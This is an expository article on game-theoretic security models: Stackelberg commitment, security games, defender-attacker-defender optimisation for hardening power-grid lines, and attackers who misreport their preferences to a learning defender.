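# Game-theoretic models of attacks on a learning defender, and how they identify critical components

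## Attack and defence as a game with an order of moves

Game-theoretic models of security treat the protection of a system as a contest between an attacker and a defender, each of whom chooses with the other's choice in mind. Airport police have used such models to schedule checkpoints, operations researchers have used them to search power grids for weak points, and computer scientists apply them to spam filters and network intrusions. One branch studies the learning defender, who sets or updates the defence from observed data, some of which the attacker can influence. Another looks for critical components, where a component is any part of the system or its defence that someone can attack or protect separately, such as a power line, sensor, data source or message channel. Both branches use a few basic ideas about games in which the players move in turn.

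### Players, payoffs and commitment

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A player can use a pure strategy, which is a single chosen action, or a mixed strategy, which draws an action at random with fixed probabilities. A player using a mixed strategy cares about the average payoff. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

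In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, and the follower sees that move before choosing its own. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe solving such a game backwards, by finding the follower's best response to every possible first move and then choosing the first move whose response leaves the leader best off. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 studied markets in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote of the English edition of von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* that the model anticipated by many years what is now called subgame perfect equilibrium, game theorists' standard solution for games with successive moves.

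A small example in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows the advantage that moving first can give. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player does better with Up than with Down whatever the column player does. The column player foresees this and picks Left, so each gets 1. If the row player instead visibly commits to Down, the column player does better with Right, and the row player gets 2. A commitment is a strategy that the leader (here the row player) fixes in advance and cannot change after the follower responds. Announcing Down without committing to it would achieve nothing, because the column player knows that the row player would always gain by switching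 to Up afterwards.

The leader can do better by choosing at random with odds it commits to in advance. If it plays Up with a 49 per cent chance and Down with a 51 per cent chance, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. This works only if the follower knows the odds but not which move was drawn. If the follower saw the drawn move before choosing, the leader could average at most 2. Guards randomise their patrols for the same reason, so that an attacker who watches for months can learn how often each gate has a guard but not which gates will have one tomorrow.

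As the odds approach even, the leader's average approaches 2.5. At exactly even odds the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, so the outcome depends on how the follower breaks the tie. The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines it by three conditions. The leader makes the best commitment given how the follower will respond, the follower plays a best response to every commitment the leader might make, and when several responses are equally good for the follower, it chooses the one that is best for the leader. In the weak version, the follower breaks ties against the leader.

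Those who defend the rule that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour treat it as a technicality, because the leader can shift the odds slightly, for example to 49 and 51, and give the follower a strict reason to choose the action the leader prefers. In almost all games this recovers nearly the full value. But Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and safe from ties or mixed and dependent on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour. In Conitzer's game, a leader who commits to even odds gets 2.5 if the follower does so and 0.5 if the follower picks Left. Shifting the odds helps less if the follower sometimes errs. At 49 and 51, a follower who picks Left loses only 0.02 but lowers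 the leader's payoff by 2. Bulinski and colleagues also note that constraints on patrol schedules can prevent a defender from making such a small adjustment.

### Zero-sum games, maximin and security games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so it doesn't matter how the attacker chooses between equally good attacks, because they are equally bad for the defender. The defender's optimal strategy is also the cautious one, called maximin, which is to choose the mix of defences whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This gives the defender the best guaranteed result, whatever the attacker wants. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 established that in a two-player zero-sum game, the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second player can hold the first. The defender therefore loses nothing by committing openly to the right mixed strategy.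 In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who chooses each move with probability one third can safely announce those probabilities, but a player who announces rock will lose to paper.

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, these ideas can lead to different strategies. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, although the defender gains different amounts from catching the attacker at each. The defender's maximin strategy covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, whereas covering each with probability 1/3 would minimise the attacker's best payoff. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) emphasises the convenience of maximin, which the defender can compute without knowing anything about the attacker's payoffs. Computing a strong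 Stackelberg equilibrium requires the attacker's type, meaning a full description of what the attacker gains or loses from each possible attack. Knowing the type lets the defender stop guarding targets that this attacker does not want.

The guard and the three targets form a security game, the class of models that brought Stackelberg's idea into practical security work. A defender spreads limited resources over a list of targets, and an attacker picks one. If the defender covers target i with probability c, the defender's average payoff from an attack there is c times the payoff for a covered target plus (1 − c) times the payoff for an uncovered one. The attacker's average payoff has the same form. More coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but their payoffs need not sum to zero, since an attacker may also care about the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value.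 The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018) dates the model to roughly a decade earlier. By 2018 it had been used in ARMOR, which scheduled road checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles airport, and in IRIS, which assigned United States air marshals to flights.

Conitzer describes an efficient way to solve a game of this kind, even though the leader has infinitely many mixed strategies to choose from. The method takes each follower action in turn, finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which that action is a best response, and keeps the best of the results. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Security games with a great many possible patrols need more efficient methods, because listing the patrols takes too long. Small games are now simple to set up, and Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*,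 specify one in a few lines of Python. On one randomly generated instance, their optimised coverage cut the defender's expected loss by about 80 per cent compared with uniform coverage. This figure is optimistic because the defender knew the attacker's payoffs exactly and every tie was broken in the defender's favour.

### Who leads

The leader-follower model fits an airport patrol, which anyone can watch, better than it fits undercover officers. If surveillance is difficult and reveals little, the attacker may act without it, and a game of simultaneous moves is then a more accurate model. Its standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies each of which is a best response to the other. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in many security games the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. If the attacker strikes a single target, and any resource that can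 cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of the group, then every optimal Stackelberg commitment is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can play it in either case. This guarantee fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as in a coordinated attack on several components, and in their experiments it then failed in a relatively large share of games.

Defences can be less effective when the attacker sees them before moving. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) modelled border patrols near Yuma, Arizona, against an infiltrator who picks the safest route. When the infiltrator could see all the defences, which were two checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, the chance of detection was 0.11. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 0.6. The modellers put little trust in the absolute numbers, and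 they expected infiltrators to learn about the hidden defences after enough crossings, so that the defender would then have to randomise.

In models of infrastructure, the attacker often moves first, and the operator of the grid or pipeline then reroutes around the damage. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can predict the operator's response perfectly. They defend this strong assumption as prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more harm. They then add an earlier move in which the defender hardens some components in view of the attacker, so the order becomes defender, attacker, operator.

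Learning changes the order again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of adjustment decides who leads. If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers study it and write messages that get past it, so the provider leads. But if the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers change their messages once a week, a sensible spammer ignores today's filter and picks the messages that will do best after the filter has adapted to them, so the spammer leads. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided the gap in speed is large enough and each side's learning meets some standard conditions.

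This makes manipulation possible, where the attacker accepts a loss now to change what the defender learns. Drivers on ride-hailing platforms used a mild form of it when they logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage, and came back at the higher fare.

Following can sometimes be an advantage, however. In one standard setting, where the decision-maker fits a logistic regression (a common statistical classifier) and the people it scores simply want higher scores, Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow. This is possible only when the two sides' interests partly coincide, because in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. A learning defender who fixes the learning rule in advance, in a form the attacker can work out, leads in choosing the rule but follows in choosing each day's defence.

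### What a component is worth

To compare components, let S be a set of them and L(S) the defender's worst-case loss when S is compromised, where the attacker uses S as harmfully as possible and the defender runs the rest as well as possible. If S is a severed power line, the attacker has nothing further to decide, so L(S) is the smallest loss the operator can achieve without the line. If S is a sensor or a data source, L(S) must account for every false reading the attacker might feed in.

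The compromise value of S is the extra loss from compromising S, L(S) − L(∅), where ∅ stands for no compromise at all. The hardening value of S also depends on the attacker's budget k, the maximum number of components the attacker can hit. It is the largest L(T) over all sets T of at most k components, minus the largest L(T) over those sets that contain nothing from S. This difference is how much the worst-case loss falls once S is out of reach and the attacker has planned again. Brown and colleagues use the word "critical" for both quantities, although the two can rank components differently.

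The most damaging single target may not belong to the most damaging pair. Suppose a town needs 100 units of power. Line A carries 40 of them to a district that no other line reaches. The other 60 can travel over line B or line C, either of which can carry all 60 alone. Losing A reduces supply by 40 units, losing only B or only C has no effect, and losing both B and C reduces supply by 60. An attacker who can cut one line therefore chooses A. An attacker who can cut two chooses B and C, because cutting A and either of the others would reduce supply by only 40.

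The worst loss after each choice of hardening looks like this:

| Hardened lines | One attack | Two attacks | Three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B and C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against two attacks, hardening B reduces the worst loss from 60 to 40, a hardening value of 20. Hardening A does not reduce it at all, even though A is the only line whose failure alone causes any loss. Against a single attack, hardening A has a value of 40 and hardening B has a value of zero.

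When the attacker can hit two lines, the best pair to harden may differ from the pair the attacker would have hit. Here the attacker would have hit B and C, but hardening both gains no more than hardening B alone, because the attacker turns to A either way. Hardening A and B removes the threat entirely. That pair has a hardening value of 60, although A alone is worth 0 and B alone 20.

The best sites to defend can change completely with the budget, so no ranked list can capture them. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck and parks it in the centre. If the town could afford two, it would park them at two other sites.

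The order of moves matters here too. The table assumes that the attacker sees which line the defender hardened. Suppose instead that the defender has one mobile guard crew and sends it to A with probability 0.4 and to B or C otherwise. The attacker knows these probabilities but must strike without seeing the crew. If the attacker hits B and C, the town loses 60 units when the crew is at A, for an average loss of 24. If the attacker hits A and either other line, the town loses 40 units when the crew is not at A, which also averages 24. This is the defender's maximin strategy, and its average loss is lower than the 40 units that a visible crew can guarantee. The defender can't do the same with a buried cable, because it stays in place and people notice the digging.

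Compromise value differs from failure probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose each line fails by accident on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. A's failures then cause an average loss of 0.4 units a day. B and C fail together on one day in ten thousand, for an average loss of 0.006 units a day. A reliability engineer would spend the money on A, which is the right choice against accidental failures. But an attacker with two attacks can disable B and C together on purpose. Grid operators routinely check that they could still meet all demand after losing any single component, and in this town that check flags A but not B or C.

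Measures of network centrality, which score a component by its position in the diagram, fail in a similar way. Line A is the only one whose removal cuts anybody off, so a score based on connectivity ranks it first whatever the attacker's budget. Brown and colleagues accept such shortcuts only where the system is very simple or the attacker happens to plan with the same shortcut.

Finally, exposure is whether a particular attacker can reach the component. Brown and colleagues treat every component as open to attack unless someone has hardened it, and vary the attacker's budget instead of guessing how likely each attack is. Knowing more about exposure can change which component is best to harden. If line C runs through a guarded tunnel that the attacker cannot enter, the pair B and C keeps its compromise value of 60, but the worst attack available to the attacker now causes a loss of 40. Hardening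 B no longer reduces the loss, while hardening A, which previously didn't help against two attacks, now reduces it to zero.

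## Choosing which power lines to protect

For a town with three power lines, a planner can check every possible attack by hand. On a grid with 69 lines, there are about 860,000 ways to cut four of them and about 8.4 billion ways to pick eight to harden, so planners need a method that finds the worst attack and the best defence without trying every combination. This problem is still simpler than those that involve learning, because the defender knows the network and chooses the protection once, and the attacker can destroy lines but cannot mislead the defender about them.

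### The attacker-defender model

After an attack, the grid operator in the model decides how much each power station generates and which customers lose supply (load shedding), minimizing the total cost of generation plus a penalty for unmet demand. Brown and colleagues describe these decisions with DC optimal power flow, a standard linear model in which the flow along a line depends on the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. This is an approximation, because real grids carry alternating current (AC), whose equations are not linear. The industry considers it good enough for security studies, and a grid operator may solve such a model thousands of times a day.

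The attacker moves before the operator and wants the operator's lowest achievable cost to be as high as possible:

max over x in X, min over y in Y(x), of c·y

Here x records which lines the attacker cuts, and X contains every attack within the attacker's budget. The operator's decisions are y, their costs are c, and Y(x) contains the operating plans still possible after attack x. The inner minimum is the loss L defined earlier for a set of severed lines, so solving the model finds the set within the attacker's budget that has the highest compromise value. Researchers call this an attacker-defender model, although the "defender" only operates the grid and does not protect any lines.

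### Merging the two problems

Standard solvers can maximise or minimise, but they cannot handle a minimum nested inside a maximum. If the operator's problem is a linear program, duality solves this by replacing the inner minimum with a maximum. Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a dual, a second linear program that maximises a value by choosing a weight for each constraint. If the original program has an optimal solution, its minimum equals the dual's maximum.

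Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) and gets its power over one line with a capacity of 60 MW. Delivery is free, and each megawatt of unmet demand costs $1,000 an hour. The operator delivers 60 MW and pays the penalty on the other 40, so the cost is $40,000 an hour. The dual has a price θ for power in the town and a rent β for each megawatt of line capacity, and it maximises 100θ − 60β. The price cannot exceed the $1,000 penalty, and the rent must be at least as high as the price because delivery is free. The best choice is $1,000 for both, which gives $100,000 − $60,000, or $40,000 again.

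Let x equal 1 if the attacker cuts the line and 0 otherwise. Brown and colleagues model the attack by charging the operator for using a severed line, at a rate high enough to make the line worthless. Reducing the line's capacity to 60(1 − x) instead would put the term 60(1 − x)β in the dual, and the program would no longer be linear because the term multiplies two unknowns. In this town a charge of $1,000 per megawatt is enough, because using the line then costs as much as leaving the demand unmet. The rule linking price and rent becomes θ − β ≤ 1,000x, and the quantity to maximise is still 100θ − 60β. If the attacker cuts the line, the rent can drop to zero while the price stays at $1,000, so the value rises to $100,000, which is the cost of leaving the whole town without power.

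Both steps are now maximisations of the same quantity, so a solver can choose the attack and the prices together. For a larger network the problem is to

maximise b·θ − u·β, subject to Aᵀθ − Fᵀβ ≤ c + FᵀPx, with β ≥ 0 and x in X.

A and b express the general operating rules, such as the balance of power at each junction, and F and u express the line capacities. P is a diagonal matrix of the penalties for using severed lines. This is a mixed-integer linear program because each entry of x must be 0 or 1, while the dual variables can be fractions. Commercial software routinely solves such programs. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, advise making the penalties as small as is mathematically valid, because solvers begin by letting x take fractional values. With a very large penalty, even a small fraction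 of an attack looks devastating, which makes the early estimates useless.

### Adding the defender's first move

The attacker-defender model shows where a grid is weak, but a planner also wants to know what to harden. The defender-attacker-defender model adds an earlier choice w, which records the hardened lines:

min over w in W, max over x in X(w), min over y in Y(x), of c·y

W contains the protection plans within the defender's budget, and X(w) contains the attacks that are still possible once the lines in plan w are protected. Planners cannot use duality to merge all three levels, because the attacker's choices are all-or-nothing and a program with such choices has no convenient dual. They therefore split the problem into two parts and alternate between them.

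Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) describe the procedure in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*. A "master problem" finds the best defence against a short list of attacks. The resulting loss is a lower bound on the true optimum, because the calculation leaves out every other attack. A "subproblem" then uses the attacker-defender model to find the worst attack on that defence. The loss from that attack is an upper bound, because the defender can already guarantee losing no more than that. The new attack joins the list, and the process repeats until the two bounds meet.

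An invented grid with five lines, P to T, shows how this works. The attacker can cut two lines and the defender can harden two. Cutting P and Q causes 100 units of damage, cutting P and R causes 90, cutting Q and S causes 80, and cutting R and T causes 70. Cutting any other pair causes 20, and losing a single line causes none. The list starts with the attack on P and Q.

| Round | Attack added to the list | Lines hardened | Optimistic loss | Worst attack on this defence | Its loss |
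|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | P and T | 0 | Q and S | 80 |
| 2 | Q and S | Q and S | 0 | P and R | 90 |
| 3 | P and R | P and Q | 0 | R and T | 70 |
| 4 | R and T | Q and R | 0 | P and S | 20 |
| 5 | P and S | Q and R | 20 | P and S | 20 |

In the fifth round both figures are 20, which proves that hardening Q and R is optimal. The procedure needed only five of the ten possible attacks.

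For each attack on the list, Brown and colleagues add a constraint to the master problem requiring the loss to be at least that attack's loss minus the most that the hardened lines could recover, which they calculate from the prices in the dual. They ignore the fact that losing a line also removes the equation tying its flow to the voltage angles, which can partly help the rest of the grid. This omission makes the constraints weaker but keeps them valid. Alderson and colleagues instead give the master problem a separate copy of the operator's decisions for every attack on the list. *Optimal Power Grid Protection through A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model* (2013) applied an algorithm of this kind, called column-and-constraint generation, to a standard test grid and found it much faster than the earlier exact method.

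Random search is a poor substitute for computing the worst attack exactly. On a model of the Soviet railway network of about 1955, Alderson and colleagues compared the worst attack for each number of cuts with 10,000 random ones. Even the most damaging random attack did far less damage than the worst attack, and nobody could have known how much less without the exact answer.

### The best eight lines on a test grid

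Brown and colleagues tried the three-stage model on a hypothetical grid that engineers use for reliability studies. The grid has two areas and a total of 48 nodes, 69 lines and 66 generating units. The attacker could target only lines and could cut four of them, while the defender could harden eight. If two lines shared the same towers, cutting one brought down both. Unmet demand cost $1,000 per megawatt-hour, so a loss of $1 million an hour means roughly 1,000 MW of unmet demand.

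With nothing hardened, the worst attack hit four lines in the same half of the grid and cost $915,023 an hour. A planner might naturally start by hardening those four lines. Brown and colleagues tested this rule by requiring the plan to include them and letting the model choose the best four others with the rest of the budget.

| Protection plan | Original targets hardened | Loss per hour after the attacker plans again |
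|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | $915,023 |
| All four original targets, plus the best four others | 4 of 4 | $538,192 |
| Best eight lines | 2 of 4 | $421,028 |

The rule of thumb leaves a loss almost 28 per cent higher than the best plan does. Its eight lines have a hardening value of $376,831 an hour, compared with $493,995 for the best eight. The best plan leaves two of the four original targets exposed, but the attacker doesn't hit them because they did their damage in combination with the other two, which are now hardened. The attacker moves to four different lines, two in each half of the grid. Hardening all four original targets is wasteful because hardening two is enough to stop the same attack.

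The 28 per cent figure comes from one grid with one pair of budgets, constant demand and equal repair times for every line, so it does not show how much the rule would waste in other cases. Brown and colleagues expect real planners to do worse, because someone who insists on covering all four targets is unlikely to choose the other four lines optimally.

### Why ranked lists fail

Many organisations use a priority list to decide which assets to protect. The United States Army, for example, scores assets by how essential they are, how exposed, how hard to repair and how likely to be attacked. The top n + 1 assets on such a list always include the top n. But, as with the bomb-disposal trucks, the best set of n + 1 assets to protect may share nothing with the best set of n.

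In the five-line grid, the best single line to harden is not one of the best two. If the defender can harden only one line, the best choice is P, because it belongs to the two most damaging attacks. The worst remaining attack then causes a loss of 80. If the defender can harden two lines, the best choice is Q and R. Together they block all four serious attacks, so P no longer needs hardening, and the worst loss falls to 20. A planner who must keep P and add one other line can reduce the worst loss only to 70.

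The attacker's best targets can also change with the number of cuts. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) models a small fuel network with two depots and 14 customers, in which delivery normally costs $25. Cutting the single most damaging link raises the cost to $33. The most damaging pair of cuts doesn't include that link, and raises the cost to $62 by isolating five customers.

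Lists do sometimes work. In the same fuel network, the best defences against three attacks form a list, with each larger plan adding one link to the previous plan. The 2014 tutorial by Alderson and colleagues reports a similar result for a real, unnamed power system. As the attacker's budget grew, some substations dropped out of the worst attack and later came back. But against one fixed attack budget, the best defences formed a list, growing from one substation to five. The tutorial attributes this to the defences all costing the same and to the system having no other small groups of especially critical substations. A planner can't tell in advance whether a system has such groups.

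Governments and utilities often need an ordered list anyway, because they build protection in stages. The planner can make one by finding the best first asset to protect, then the best second asset given the first, and so on. Comparing the result with the unrestricted optimum shows how much worse the list performs. In the five-line grid, the difference is 50.

### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the attacker knows the grid perfectly. Brown and colleagues defend this assumption as prudent, and their own exercises suggest it is plausible. They had teams of military officers plan attacks on real infrastructure using only public sources, which often contained all the necessary information. Planning for such an attacker guarantees that, with the best eight lines hardened, no attack on four lines of the test grid costs more than $421,028 an hour in the model, however the attacker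 chooses them. But the plan may not be the best use of money against a less capable attacker, who might never find the combinations of lines that it blocks.

One alternative is to assign probabilities to different attacks and minimise the average loss. Alderson and colleagues accept this approach for storms and accidents, where past data are plentiful. For deliberate attacks, they share the United States National Research Council's objection that nobody can validate such probabilities. They consider combining the two approaches an unsolved problem.

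The model also assumes that the operator always finds the cheapest possible response to an attack. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they saw no difficulty with this, and that a simple adjustment to the costs could allow for some kinds of inefficiency. But if a control room reacts slowly or badly, the real loss will be higher than the model's figure. This assumption is therefore less cautious than overrating the attacker, which makes the defender overestimate the loss.

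The attack budget is also a guess. Some operators assume a budget of one component. When Alderson and colleagues asked a grid operator about losing several components at once, the operator first answered, "Oh, that just can't happen", because single failures had been rare and quick to repair. Brown and colleagues suggest choosing a budget that is clearly generous to the attacker, such as ten substations in one region. A plan made for ten attacks also limits the damage from fewer, but it may be a poor plan against two.

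In the fuel network, the best plan depends on the number of attacks. Suppose the defender has four units of money, protecting a link costs one unit, and building a new link that nobody can attack costs two. The best plan against two attacks is to build two new links, but against five it is to protect four existing ones. Alderson and colleagues therefore plot the worst-case cost of each plan against the number of attacks, and call the result a resilience curve. They compared three plans for a budget of two units and favoured building a particular new link, which gave the lowest cost for every number of attacks except two, where it was a close second. *Resilience Improving Strategy for Power Systems With High Wind Power Penetration* includes the uncertainty in the optimisation, by choosing which lines to harden against a set of possible attack budgets.

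Finally, these experiments assume that attacks on hardened lines always fail and attacks on other lines always succeed. An optimal plan can depend heavily on this assumption, because it spends as little as possible on blocking each attack. In the five-line grid, hardening Q and R reduces the worst loss to 20. But if the protection on Q does not work and the attacker knows it, the attacker can cut P and Q for a loss of 100, the same as with no hardening. Hardening P and Q instead leaves a worst loss of 70, but if either protection fails, the loss is at most 90. The general model in the 2014 tutorial can represent partial protection by letting each defensive measure reduce the effect of an attack by a different amount. The planner then needs to know how well each measure works, and the tutorial relies on rough judgement for this in its unclassified studies.

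### Larger grids and better physics

In 2006 Brown and colleagues could solve the attacker-defender model for full-scale grids, but they could solve the three-stage model only for modest test systems. By 2015 Alderson and colleagues could cite attacker-defender studies with thousands of nodes. Other studies modeled the operator's response in more detail. *Achieving Cost-Effective Power Grid Hardening through Transmission Network Topology Control* (2014) let the operator switch lines on and off after the attack, which can steer power away from overloaded lines. Because each line must be either on or off, the simple use of duality no longer works, and solving the model required nesting one decomposition inside another.

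Recent work has made the three-stage problem easier to solve repeatedly. In *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025) first use the attacker-defender model to list the most damaging attacks in order. They solve the model, forbid the attack it found, and solve it again. A second program then chooses which components to harden to block as many attacks as possible, starting with the most damaging and skipping none. On the five-line grid, it would pick Q and R, which block the top four attacks. The attacker in this model can disconnect generators through their communication links as well as cut lines.

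Tönges and colleagues tested the method on five benchmark grids, the largest with 120 nodes and 154 lines and transformers. With up to four attacks and up to five protected components, choosing the protection took about a second or less on a laptop, excluding the time needed to compile the lists, which held between 216 and 526 attacks each. Once a list exists, the planner can change the protection budget, or combine lists from different hours of the day, without starting again. On a 30-node grid, the best single component to protect was not part of the best plan at some larger budgets, so ranked lists can fail on benchmark grids as well as in invented examples. The results also depended on which components the attacker could hit. In the grids connected to a larger outside network, the most critical components were transformers, which Brown and colleagues had excluded from attack.

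All of these results use the DC approximation, and a second study suggests that it misses real weaknesses. In *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases*, Tönges, Braun and Härtel (2025) compared it with a more detailed linear approximation of AC power flow, which includes voltage levels and reactive power (the part of AC power that supports voltage without delivering net energy). They used an 82-node grid at 16 moments over two days. For each moment, they found the AC model's five worst attacks on pairs of components. More than 15 per cent of these were missing from the DC model's lists, each of which held at least 50 of its worst attacks. The AC model is itself an approximation, so the true number of missed attacks could be higher or lower.

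This weakens the claim that the model is prudent. The guarantee covers attackers who know less than the planner's model contains, but not an attacker who exploits a voltage problem that the planner's model leaves out, even if the attacker finds it by luck.

In the same study, Tönges and colleagues found that the choice of lines to protect depends heavily on the hour. They used the DC model to examine 1,344 quarter-hours and averaged the damage of each attack over all of them. One attack had the second-highest average, more than 77 per cent of the maximum, but seldom ranked near the top in any single quarter-hour. A planner who looked only at the worst attack in each quarter-hour would often have missed it. Brown and colleagues could not have found such an attack, because their experiment used a single level of demand.

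The full AC equations are much harder to use because they are not convex, so a solver can settle on a response that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, avoid solving the equations afresh for every attack. They train a neural network on solved examples to predict the operator's smallest loss for any combination of outages and demand, then search for the outages with the highest predicted loss. Because the network's predictions are imperfect, they also require each candidate attack to satisfy a relaxed version of the AC equations. On grids with 14 and 118 nodes, the search took less than a minute, and its results were on average within 5.8 per cent of those from conventional methods. Even a small gap means that a more damaging attack may exist. The method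 covers only the attacker and the operator, so choosing what to harden requires another model.

Cho and colleagues also exclude every attack that splits the grid into separate parts, because each part would need its own model of voltage and power balance. This restriction matters for finding critical lines. On the 82-node grid, Tönges and colleagues found that the worst attacks mostly hit lines that were a location's only connection to the network, and cutting such a line splits the grid.

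## A guard schedule learned from the attacker's choices

A power grid planner knows the network and prepares for the worst attack on it. An agency that guards several sites could often do better than preparing for the worst case if it knew which sites the attacker wanted most. It seldom knows this in advance, but one way to learn it is to watch what the attacker does.

### Learning by trial

Gan and colleagues study a small game in which one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither side gains or loses anything. The defender knows its own losses but not the attacker's gains.

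Suppose the guard covers A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − c, so its expected value to the attacker is 3(1 − c), while the expected value of an attack on B is c. An honest attacker, who always picks the better target, hits A when c is below 3/4 and B when c is above 3/4. The defender can find this switching point by trial. The attacker hits A when c is 0.5 and B when c is 0.9, so the defender tries the midpoint, 0.7. The attacker hits A again, so the defender tries 0.8, midway between 0.7 and 0.9. This time the attacker hits B, which places the switching point between 0.7 and 0.8. The defender can keep testing midpoints, halving the range with each trial.

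The switching point is also the best schedule. When A's coverage is below it, the attacker hits A, so the defender gains by covering A more. When A's coverage is above it, the attacker hits B, which has little cover. At the switching point, coverage is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, and either target is worth 3/4 to the attacker. Under the usual rule for ties, the attacker hits A and the defender loses 1/4 on average. If the attacker hit B instead, the defender would lose 3/4, so a careful defender keeps A's coverage just below 3/4.

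With more targets, the possible schedules divide into regions, one for each target the attacker might prefer, and the defender has to find the boundaries between them. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to a 2009 algorithm whose number of trials could grow exponentially with the number of defender actions and the precision of the payoffs. A better algorithm from 2019 assumed, among other things, that an attacker indifferent between targets would choose whichever one the algorithm needed. Bacchiocchi and colleagues removed these assumptions, but their method can still need exponentially many trials when both players have many actions. An earlier proof shows that this is unavoidable in general.

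Security games are easier, because more cover always makes a target less attractive. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) consider only schedules that waste no cover on targets the attacker would ignore anyway. They prove that, among these, the best schedule for the defender also gives the attacker the lowest payoff. Their algorithm, Clinch, keeps a lower and an upper limit for the best coverage of each target and tries a schedule in the middle of the remaining range. If the attacker hits a target, that target's best coverage must be at least what the defender just tried, so Clinch raises the lower limit. For n targets, Clinch needs roughly n trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier method needed about n³.

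In their basic form, all these methods assume that the attacker's choice of target shows what the attacker wants. But an attacker who knows the defender is watching can also choose a target to influence what the defender concludes.

### A false attacker type

Suppose the attacker in the guard example behaves as if A were worth only 1. It switches to B as soon as c passes 1/2, so the defender, running the same search, settles on coverage of 1/2 for each target. The attacker then attacks A, which is really worth 3 to it, and succeeds half the time. This doubles the attacker's average gain from 3/4 to 3/2 and the defender's loss from 1/4 to 1/2.

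Lying lowers the attacker's payoff while the defender is still learning. When the defender covers A with probability 0.7, the attacker has to hit B for an average gain of 0.7, although A would have given 0.9. But no false answer in this game loses the attacker as much as 1, and the resulting schedule gives the attacker an extra 3/4 in every later round, which soon makes up for the loss. Gan and colleagues leave the learning phase out of the payoffs because they expect it to be much shorter than the time the defender spends using the schedule. They model it as a single step in which the attacker reports a type, true or false. One reviewer of their submission to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected that "the learning process for the defender is missing".

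Once the defender has settled on a schedule, the attacker can keep up the lie without losing any payoff. An attacker that valued A and B equally would be indifferent between them at equal coverage, so repeated attacks on A are consistent with the false type. The defender therefore can't detect the lie from the attacks, however long it watches.

The false type in this example makes the game zero-sum, because the attacker pretends that its gain from each target equals the defender's loss. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that in any security game of this kind, whatever the attacker really wants, at least one of its best lies leads the defender to play a maximin strategy.

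The proof limits how much the attacker can gain by lying about its type. The defender can always play its maximin strategy, so it never settles on a schedule from which it expects a lower payoff. The attacker must keep acting as the false type would, so it hits the target the defender expects. That target must therefore have at least the minimum cover that gives the defender its maximin payoff. In the guard example, the maximin loss is 1/2, so the minimum cover is 1/2 for either target. The attacker wants as little cover as possible on the target it hits, so the minimum is the best it can get. One maximin schedule gives every target exactly its minimum cover, and once the defender plays it, the attacker can hit the target it likes best.

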